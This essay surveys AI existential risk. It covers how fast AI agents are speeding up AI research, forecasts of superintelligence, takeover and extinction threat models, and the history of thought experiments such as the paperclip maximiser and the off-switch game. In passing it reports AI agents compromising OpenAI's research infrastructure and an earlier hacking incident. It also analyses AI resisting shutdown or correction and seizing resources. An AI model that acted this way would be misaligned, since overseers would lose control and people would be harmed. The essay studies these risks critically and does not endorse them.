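EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

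| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but they still could not complete about two-thirds of them without help. In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities. So the agents were doing a large amount of research work, but mostly within projects that people had chosen.

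The amount of work AI agents do is growing very quickly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates the recent growth rate by valuing this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Progress doesn't rise in proportion to use, however, because the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' time. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

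*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an attempt to measure the overall effect by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

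The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible.

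If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have speeded up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, reasons in three steps:

- Training compute also contributes to progress and hasn't speeded up, so improvements in software must be arriving about two to three times as fast.
- Experiments limit those improvements, so on the simple assumption described earlier, labour must be the square of that, or about four to nine times as productive.
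- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure might be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the figure of ten. But people often judge their own productivity poorly, and Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses similar reasoning in the other direction, and estimates that making staff four times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 1.75 times.

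A powerful new tool speeds up researchers' work for a while even when *r* is low, so a doubled pace does not show that *r* is above 1. The best evidence for an explosion would be a pace that kept rising while computing power kept growing at the same rate. The METR team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes an explosion more likely, but one year of faster progress is too short a record to establish it.

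People can also still interrupt the process. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it placed new restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power those models used in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved other models onto the freed computers, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

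### Forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

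Patel's main reason for the change is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because a company benefits from any change that makes training more efficient, even if it doesn't lead to a deeper theory. This is a good reply, but it leaves out the difficulty of checking results. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while testing a new way to train a large model may require an expensive training run.

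Researchers disagree about the timing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of METR's result predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In the model above, this amounts to assuming that *r* is high enough to overcome the limits on experiments.

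Patel doesn't think AI can already do most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and calls it naive to think that GPT-6 could automate all office work. AI might therefore speed up its own development well before it can replace most other workers.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are at least easy to check: AI will be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

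## From misaligned power to catastrophe

Suppose companies have built an AI that is far more capable than people and seeks power nobody meant it to have. Carlsmith's two remaining premises are that such systems would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith originally put the first at 40% and the second at 95%.

### Three ways for an AI to harm people

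A powerful AI could harm people because they are in its way, because they have something it can use, or as a side effect of something else it is doing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds the first two in the paperclip maximiser, which might kill people to stop them from switching it off and might turn their bodies into paperclips. The use of their bodies is the idea behind the well-known remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. An AI might also harm people as a side effect if it built so many factories that their waste heat made the Earth too hot to live on.

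*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of everyone or almost everyone by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Deaths from waste heat would belong in the last group, so a search for hostile plans might not reveal the danger.

People are an obstacle to an AI only while they can interfere with it. It could stop them from interfering by killing them, but disarming them or persuading them that nothing was wrong might be enough. The need to remove obstacles is therefore a good reason to expect disempowerment but a weaker reason to expect extinction.

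An AI would also have little reason to hunt people down for their atoms. All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. The land, water and electricity that people depend on would be much more useful to it, and losing those would be just as deadly for people.

Side effects of the AI's actions could kill people who posed no threat and owned nothing the AI wanted. The AI would only have to care less about their survival than about what it would give up to avoid the damage, so the risk depends heavily on how much it would have to give up.

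### Whether people would be cheap to spare

MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues against the hope that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. It accepts that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or less than one part in two billion. The essay compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, a request he would refuse even though he could easily afford the money.

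The comparison shows that an AI would need some reason to leave the gap, even though doing so would give up very little sunlight. But Arnault would surely pay $77 to save humanity. Likewise, if all the sunlight is worth 1 to an AI, it will leave the gap as long as it values humanity's survival at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Soares accordingly limits his argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* to an AI that is completely indifferent to people. This is a strong assumption about systems that have learned from human writing, since they may well pick up at least a little concern for people.

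However, a little concern for people might not protect them during a takeover, when sparing them could require a much larger sacrifice. If leaving people free lowered the AI's chance of success by one percentage point, its expected loss would be about 20 million times the loss from the gap in its solar collectors. Protecting the Earth could also slow the AI's early growth, while all its factories were still on Earth. A patient AI might accept a month's delay, which is less than a ten-billionth of a billion years, but an AI with a rival might not. An AI that cared only slightly about humanity might also be content to keep just a few thousand people alive.

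Another hope is that people could trade with the AI. Trade would protect people while the AI needed them to run power stations and chip factories, but probably not after robots could do those jobs more cheaply. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But this result compares trading with leaving each other alone, and a powerful AI could also take what it wanted. If the land that feeds one worker could power computers that did a hundred times as much work, the AI would gain more by taking the land. Similarly, horses could still pull ploughs after the invention of the tractor, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because their work was no longer worth the cost of their food.

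Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a large fraction of people would die if misaligned AI systems took over, but considers human extinction unlikely. The notes, which describe themselves as speculative, add that whether the expected share of deaths is 25% or 90% shouldn't much change what people do now. That seems right, since 25% of humanity is about two billion people.

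### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

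| Threat | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive |
| Engineered disease | A plausible extinction threat, though isolated communities would be hard to reach |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would not be enough, but deliberate and far more extreme warming could be |

The team concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

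They also said an AI would need four things: to adopt extinction as an objective, to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and to be able to keep going without people. The team thinks an attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Some of the obstacles could also weaken. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND's judgement that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used relies on strict safeguards, and could change if armed forces give AI a part in launch decisions.

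The first condition fits deliberate attacks better than side effects. Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but an AI that made the Earth uninhabitable through its own industry would not need extinction as an objective.

The Existential Risk Observatory makes the broader objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

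The Observatory is right that taking control could be much easier than killing everyone, so RAND's results have little bearing on Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. But the Dutch could expect most of them to survive the occupation. People who expected an AI to exterminate them would have much less reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its intentions or leave them no way to resist.

### Four survival stories

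In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. In each of their four stories, one of these premises is false.

| Story | What saves humanity | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Millions of AI systems at roughly the human level might be dangerous enough |
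| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | AI systems and people compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks add up over thousands of years |

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the most plausible ways to get a ban, provided that AI clearly caused it and there was no easy fix. They point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. If they are right, a safety measure that prevents a moderate disaster might also prevent the ban that would have stopped a much worse one.

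The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several replies. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would treat the victims as mere means. Replying to a different commentary, Cappelen and colleagues say they favour making use of accidents that happen anyway, not causing or allowing them.

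An AI that cared only about mathematics might not want to destroy anyone. But if it flew off into space, companies would go back to building one they could use, and humanity would face the same danger again.

Oversight is difficult partly because small annual risks add up. If the risk of destruction is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 3,000 years is only about 5%. For a 90% chance, the annual risk would have to stay below about 0.004%. These calculations assume that the risk doesn't fall. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never reach 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so smoothly, because each new ability might be dangerous until researchers learned to control it.

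To estimate the probability of destruction, they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The result is 6.25% if each story has a 50% chance of success, 0.01% if each has a 90% chance, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance. They consider the 90% figures unreasonable. Someone who saw an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus holds would still need to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk at 5% or less.

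The order matters when choosing these numbers because oversight is needed only if alignment has already failed. The people doing it would then be dealing with systems whose goals lead them to destroy humanity. If we lower oversight's chance of success from 50% to 20% and leave the others at 50%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 10%.

Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that there may be other survival stories. Leaving one out makes the risk look too high, whereas leaving a route to catastrophe out of Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too low. Dung therefore treats the survival-story method as giving an upper bound on the risk and Carlsmith's as giving a lower bound. The bounds hold only if the estimates for the listed stories and routes are accurate.

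Dung's main example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can defeat the others. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add it as a fifth story, which would cut their 6.25% to about 3% if it also had a 50% chance. They still think their list covers most of the possibilities, much as someone can list the likely reasons for a friend to miss a party. That comparison seems too generous to their list, because nobody has experience of living with superintelligence to draw on, as they do with parties.

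### Whether conflicting goals lead to destruction

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* argues that Cappelen and colleagues establish that AI would come into conflict with humans, but then assume that this conflict would destroy humanity. Nation states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict. Nobody would infer from this alone that powerful states will destroy humanity. We would want to know how they would do it, for example with nuclear weapons, and what the people in charge of those weapons were like.

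Svarc makes a similar objection to the appeal to instrumental convergence. A parent needs some power to look after a child, but doesn't always benefit from more. Like Thorstad, Svarc objects that the thesis doesn't show how far AI systems would go for power, and that Cappelen and colleagues don't show this either.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they meant only to show that 90% is too high an estimate of the chance of successful alignment. They add that fear of retaliation often restrains states, but this requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power, and people may have no way to deter a superintelligence. States might also cause extinction, given thousands of years.

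Deterrence can't be the whole explanation, since Luxembourg has survived beside much stronger neighbours. Strong states have other reasons not to destroy weak ones. Their citizens may object to a massacre, their allies may intervene, and living people can work and pay taxes. Where such restraints were weak, as in many colonial conquests, stronger societies sometimes destroyed weaker ones. Svarc is right that conflict needn't end in destruction, but the example of nation states is reassuring only if an AI would have similar reasons to hold back.

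How people treat AI systems might also matter. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems would be more likely to turn against people if companies kept replacing the systems, took the products of their work and blocked most of their goals. They therefore see some value in treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights. This could help with a system whose goal was security, but would do little to restrain one that could always achieve more by taking everything.

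Having many AI systems might be safer than having one. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being aligned. If a single system takes control, humanity has a 20% chance of survival. If there are many systems and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones might end up with about a fifth of all resources, and most people would prefer a guaranteed fifth to a 20% chance of everything. Cappelen and colleagues, who describe a simple model like this, say it could fail if the systems fight, if the aligned ones are weaker, or if the misaligned ones can easily kill everyone despite the others. The calculation also depends on the systems being different. If they were copies of one model, they would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned.

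### One takeover or many smaller failures

In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller harms such as cyberattacks, false information and lost jobs would gradually weaken society until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse.

Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Banks gradually reduce their cash reserves, though none of them intends to wreck the economy. For years nothing seems wrong, because a bank in trouble can borrow from another. Then a shock arrives when too many banks are short of cash. If AI risk builds up in the same way, there may be no early accident to prompt a ban.

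It may also be hard to say when to stop. If each of 100 new AI systems adds a 0.1% risk of collapse, no single system looks alarming, but together they create a risk of about 9.5%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an ideal regulator would count how much harder each decision makes it to give up AI later, and would stop once the total passed an acceptable limit. They concede that in practice it would be hard to know when that had happened.

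An accumulative catastrophe doesn't require any AI to have goals, so someone could reject most of the argument about misaligned power-seeking and still fear this kind of catastrophe. Likewise, evidence of social harm from AI does little to support the power-seeking argument. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less likely than the decisive one, but accepts that the case for it needs more support. The hardest claim to support is probably that the collapse would be permanent. Economies have recovered from past financial crises, and survivors of a collapse would be free to rebuild if they had no opponent, whereas a power-seeking AI would have a reason to stop them.

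Systems with goals could also take power slowly. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who worked on the idea of "gradual disempowerment" thinks people could lose power quickly, to a rogue AI like the one in *AI 2027*, or gradually. Carlsmith's premise covers both, since it doesn't require people to lose power all at once.

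### When survival would still be a catastrophe

Some people who give a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others use the word more broadly (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people largely free in their private lives. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise could cover such a world if the loss of control were permanent, so the two sets of estimates aren't directly comparable.

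Vredenburgh would add a future in which people survive but their lives are permanently very poor. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that competition for resources would lead to this future, because an AI willing to push people down to subsistence would presumably push them further, into extinction. But an AI that valued human survival slightly and didn't value human happiness at all might stop at subsistence.

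The hardest case is comfortable disempowerment. Suppose people live well on Earth forever, while an AI uses everything else it can reach to make paperclips. Those who think most of humanity's future value lies in what vast numbers of later generations could do beyond Earth will call this an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of that value is lost. Those who care mainly about how well people on Earth live may not call it one, but they would still have reason to worry that nobody could do anything if the AI began to treat people worse.

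Thorstad cites philosophers who would reject the catastrophe premise for other reasons. Some hold that creating happy people does not make the world better, so nothing is lost if future generations never exist. Others think our descendants might suffer. These views mainly challenge the claim that extinction is enormously worse than a disaster with some survivors, or that comfortable disempowerment is a catastrophe, and neither makes it acceptable to kill eight billion people.

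Others would welcome a successor to humanity. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review in Mindplex, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely discuss the reviewer's favourite argument for building superintelligence. The reviewer finds at most a passing question about whether being replaced by something smarter would give humanity's death meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares object to rushing, but the review quotes them as agreeing that life from Earth should eventually fill the stars, and reports that for them this includes superhuman artificial minds.

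The two sides may therefore disagree less about whether a machine could be a worthy successor than about whether the first superintelligence would be one. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone wouldn't make it worthy, because a brilliant machine could fill the galaxy with paperclips without enjoying them or anything else. Anyone defending replacement would have to show that the AI would value or experience something worthwhile, which is hard to take for granted because it is difficult to give an AI the right goals.

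## Where the images came from and what each one shows

The paperclip maximiser belongs to an old family of stories in which someone gets exactly what they asked for and regrets it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied these stories to machines. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) he retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200. The next day they learn that machinery has killed their son at work, and his employer offers them £200 in compensation. Wiener also liked Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and doesn't know the spell that stops it. In 1960 he had warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they can't interrupt should be quite sure it is the purpose they want.

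These fables illustrate one part of the alignment difficulty premise, that people find it hard to state everything they care about. Magic stands in for the machine's power and goes unexplained, and the fables don't depict power-seeking. The broom doesn't try to keep the apprentice from learning the spell, and the sorcerer stops it with a few words when he gets home.

### King Midas and the cancer cure

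Stuart Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for the difficulty of stating what we want. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. His wish made no exception for food because he had never had to think about it, and an engineer who writes down an objective for a machine can easily leave out something just as obvious.

In Ovid's version, Midas begs the god to take the gift back, and the god tells him to wash it off in a river. The catastrophe argument assumes that the AI would resist correction, and the myth gives no reason to expect that.

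Russell's example of an AI that gives people tumours to speed up cancer research is a modern Midas story. It is more disturbing than the original because the wish is admirable and the method has some logic, since more patients allow more trials at once. The example assumes that the objective counts only the speed of the cure, and that the machine could infect or poison billions of people without anyone stopping it. It fits a machine that pursues a fixed formula better than it fits a language model, which would have to understand the wish and disregard it.

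### The machine that wanted a proof

Another story adds a conflict over resources. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out, and the AI turns the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone in the process. Writers usually credit Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with a version in which the machine seizes the Earth's resources. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky. Muehlhauser lists a 1984 text by Minsky among early works on machines whose rules have unintended consequences, so the attribution is plausible but not firmly established. Yudkowsky discussed the scenario in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

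The Riemann machine is probably the clearest illustration of instrumental convergence. A proof uses up no matter and harms nobody. All the damage comes from the computers, which the machine builds only as a means to the proof. The story assumes that the machine could seize a solar system, that it has no goal except the proof, and that the computers it already has are not enough.

Existing computers turned out to be enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude, and nobody reported that Claude had seized any computers to find it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several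 checking programs. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he steered the work to the right starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof is evidence against the belief that an AI would be out of control just because it could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some people came close to believing this. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

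It is a poor test of the story itself, however. The imaginary machine takes over the solar system because it wants only the proof, can't get it with the computers it has, and is able to take more. Claude had the computers it needed and had learned to value other things, and it was almost certainly unable to take over the Earth. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a closer parallel from the summer, when a member of staff asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the relevant numbers obey the hypothesis. More computing power might have helped, and there is no sign that Claude tried to take any. That is mildly reassuring about Claude, but it doesn't show what a more single-minded and more powerful system would do.

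Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is more hopeful. AI has become superhuman at research before gaining broad independence in the world, and Claude can work unsupervised for weeks without giving up or breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Such a system might be able to do the research needed to make its successors safe. But Snider also expects that security measures added after an earlier hacking incident would have stopped a break-in, so it is hard to know how much of this restraint comes from Claude's motives. A commenter replied that the news is excellent if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but much less good if alignment is far harder or has no lasting solution. Alignment is also harder to check than a proof, because no program can confirm that a system is aligned the way a proof checker can confirm that a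 proof is correct.

Yudkowsky and Häggström take the proof as a warning about capability. Yudkowsky compares it to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests that the company could enrich it further. Häggström thinks skill at mathematics has much in common with skill at AI research. Nate Soares answered the suggestion that the problem was merely easier than expected by saying that finding much better AI algorithms might be too. This seems a fair reading of the possibility premise, and it is compatible with Snider's reading of Claude's behaviour. Days before the announcement, the central forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that the hypothesis would be settled in 2035.

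### Who invented the paperclip maximiser

The earliest known mention of the paperclips is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for technological optimists. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he thought the hostile AIs he had in mind would have any of the qualities under discussion beyond a pure computational intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't explain the example or present it as new. Here the paperclips seem to illustrate the catastrophe premise: a machine could replace humanity and have nothing worth admiring except its intelligence.

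Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* at a conference that summer. He first uses paperclips as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence could have and would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter". He uses them again when he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system that leads the machine to turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

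Yudkowsky's message came first, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before presenting it, and the two knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits no one for the paperclips. The two men may have invented the example separately, or one may have got it from the other in conversation. Bostrom's is the earliest known version told as a story, and the one most people have heard.

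Later writers added details. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, somebody tells the AI to improve a paperclip factory's output. Bostrom's 2003 paper has no factory and doesn't explain what the programmers were trying to do. These details make the story easier to follow, but they also make it sound like a warning about careless instructions.

### Two lessons from one paperclip

Yudkowsky has since said that he intended a different lesson. According to LessWrong's current entry on the subject, it was that people could give an AI one goal and its internal processes could settle on another, which would look completely arbitrary to us. In this version, the AI ends up with the goal of making a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip, though nobody asked for paperclips. The entry now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer", because a squiggle is harder to mistake for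 something people asked the AI to make.

The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes resembles Bostrom's machine on a small scale, and the agent that hoarded keys is closer to Yudkowsky's. A better specification would therefore have prevented the disaster only in Bostrom's version.

Yudkowsky's version fits present training methods better. But the key collector's goal was close to the intended one, whereas a squiggle has no connection with anything in training. The squiggle example therefore assumes a much more extreme failure than researchers have observed. The 2003 message also gives little evidence of which lesson Yudkowsky had in mind at the time, so the later account rests mainly on his recollection.

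### Atoms and smiling faces

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for ...". The sentence is a one-line version of instrumental convergence, in which an AI harms people because it competes for resources rather than because it hates them. In the chapter, Yudkowsky pairs it with the claim that an AI would run so much faster than people that they would lose before they had finished deciding to act. Quoted alone, the sentence leaves out this assumption about speed and power. It also assumes that the AI gives people no weight.

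Yudkowsky used the same idea in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on the economics website Econlib. Caplan replied that he found the prospect no scarier than the "un-nice governments" that already exist. He added that human error and passion had played such a large role in nuclear politics that giving AI a bigger role made him slightly less worried. His comparison is a useful reminder that the powerful are often indifferent to others, but even a brutal government needs living people, and the machine in the atoms sentence does not.

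The tiny smiling faces come from the same chapter. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines could first learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that more powerful machines could then have human happiness, recognised in this way, as their basic value. Yudkowsky objected that a detector that works well on ordinary photographs might give its highest score to a microscopic picture of a smile. A superintelligence whose goal was to maximise that score could fill the galaxy with such pictures and have no need for people.

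To show how a detector can learn the wrong thing, Yudkowsky told a story about a neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds. He added that the story might be apocryphal, since he couldn't find a first-hand report.

Hibbard (2006) disputed a draft of the chapter on a mailing list. Yudkowsky argued that the problem he had identified applied to learning from examples and rewards in general, and that Hibbard could always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. He also said that his machines could learn to predict and value people's future happiness, which would make a single smile in a photograph much less important.

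Hibbard was right that one anecdote, which may never have happened, doesn't prove that every method will fail. But predicting happiness doesn't remove the difficulty, because the machine still needs a measure of whether its predictions came true, and that measure could be wrong in the same way. Of all the images, the smiling faces best show how a good intention could turn into a bad goal. Like the others, this image depends on the assumption that the finished machine would be powerful enough to act on that goal unopposed.

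### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell was using the example of the coffee robot by 2017, when he told a TED audience that the robot might disable its own off switch and then taser the other customers in Starbucks. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, on the assumption that the machine can overpower the customers.

It also assumes that the robot is certain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell and three colleagues worked out what changes if the robot is uncertain. Suppose it is considering a shortcut to the front of the queue. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner would approve, making the shortcut worth 10, and a 30% chance that the shortcut would do harm, making it worth −20. The owner knows which is true and can switch the robot off, an outcome worth 0.

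| What the robot does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Disables the switch and takes the shortcut | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Leaves the switch alone and lets the owner decide | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

The uncertain robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because an owner who reaches for the switch gives the robot information about what to do. If the robot were certain that the shortcut was worth 10, the switch would have no value to the robot, and any chance that the owner would press it by mistake would be a reason to disable it.

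This shows that not every objective gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. But the solution depends on the robot judging its owner to be reliable enough. If the owner wrongly switched it off in nine out of ten cases where the shortcut was fine, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.7, and the robot would disable it. A machine much more capable than people might judge them to be that unreliable. Developers would also have to train a system that really was uncertain in this way, so the alignment difficulty premise applies here too.

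### Playing the paperclip maximiser

In *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player is the AI. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay scathing about Bostrom, traces the game to his thought experiment. The player starts by clicking a button to make paperclips one at a time, then buys wire, machines and advertising. People give the AI more processors and memory as they come to trust it, and the player can win extra trust by curing cancer or achieving world peace. Then the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, and people disappear from the game. The player spends the rest of it turning the Earth, and later the universe, into paperclips.

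The game conveys instrumental convergence better than any of the written versions, because the player has no interest in paperclips and still ends up wanting computing power and trust. It also depicts an AI that understands people well and cures their diseases to gain their trust. Later, some of the probes the player sends into space lose the original goal and turn against the rest, so the player learns why an AI might want to keep its goals and those of its copies from changing.

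However, the player makes these choices because Lantz left out the alternatives. The game has no button for stopping at a million paperclips or asking people what they want, and nobody tries to turn the AI off. Players who wipe out humanity in the game show how easily a rising number can hold a person's attention, but their behavior is not evidence that a trained system would value one number above everything else.

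### The paperclip story as an argument

In the paperclip story, an AI wants only paperclips, can never have enough of them, is far more capable than everyone else and has no rivals. Under those conditions, humanity probably loses everything. But the story gives no reason to expect an AI like this, and Bostrom himself described the ideas in his paper as a "cartoonish sketch". We can see how much the conclusion depends on each condition by dropping it.

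In the paper, Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence one top goal, though he thought people might not have one, because a machine whose top goal was friendliness would have no reason to give it up. This safety measure would produce the paperclip maximiser if the programmers chose the wrong goal. Giving the machine more goals helps only if some of them concern people. An AI that valued paperclips and staples equally would fill half of space with each, and people would be no better off. If it also cared about human welfare, the outcome would depend on how much it cared and whether its other goals could come to outweigh that concern.

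Limiting how many paperclips the AI wants makes a bigger difference. An AI that valued its first million paperclips highly and cared little about the rest would gain almost nothing by taking the Earth apart. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* counters that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might never stop counting them, since it could never be certain of the total. This is the problem of the assistant that keeps rechecking its spreadsheet, and it has the same solutions. The story therefore gives much less reason to worry about limited tasks than about jobs that never end.

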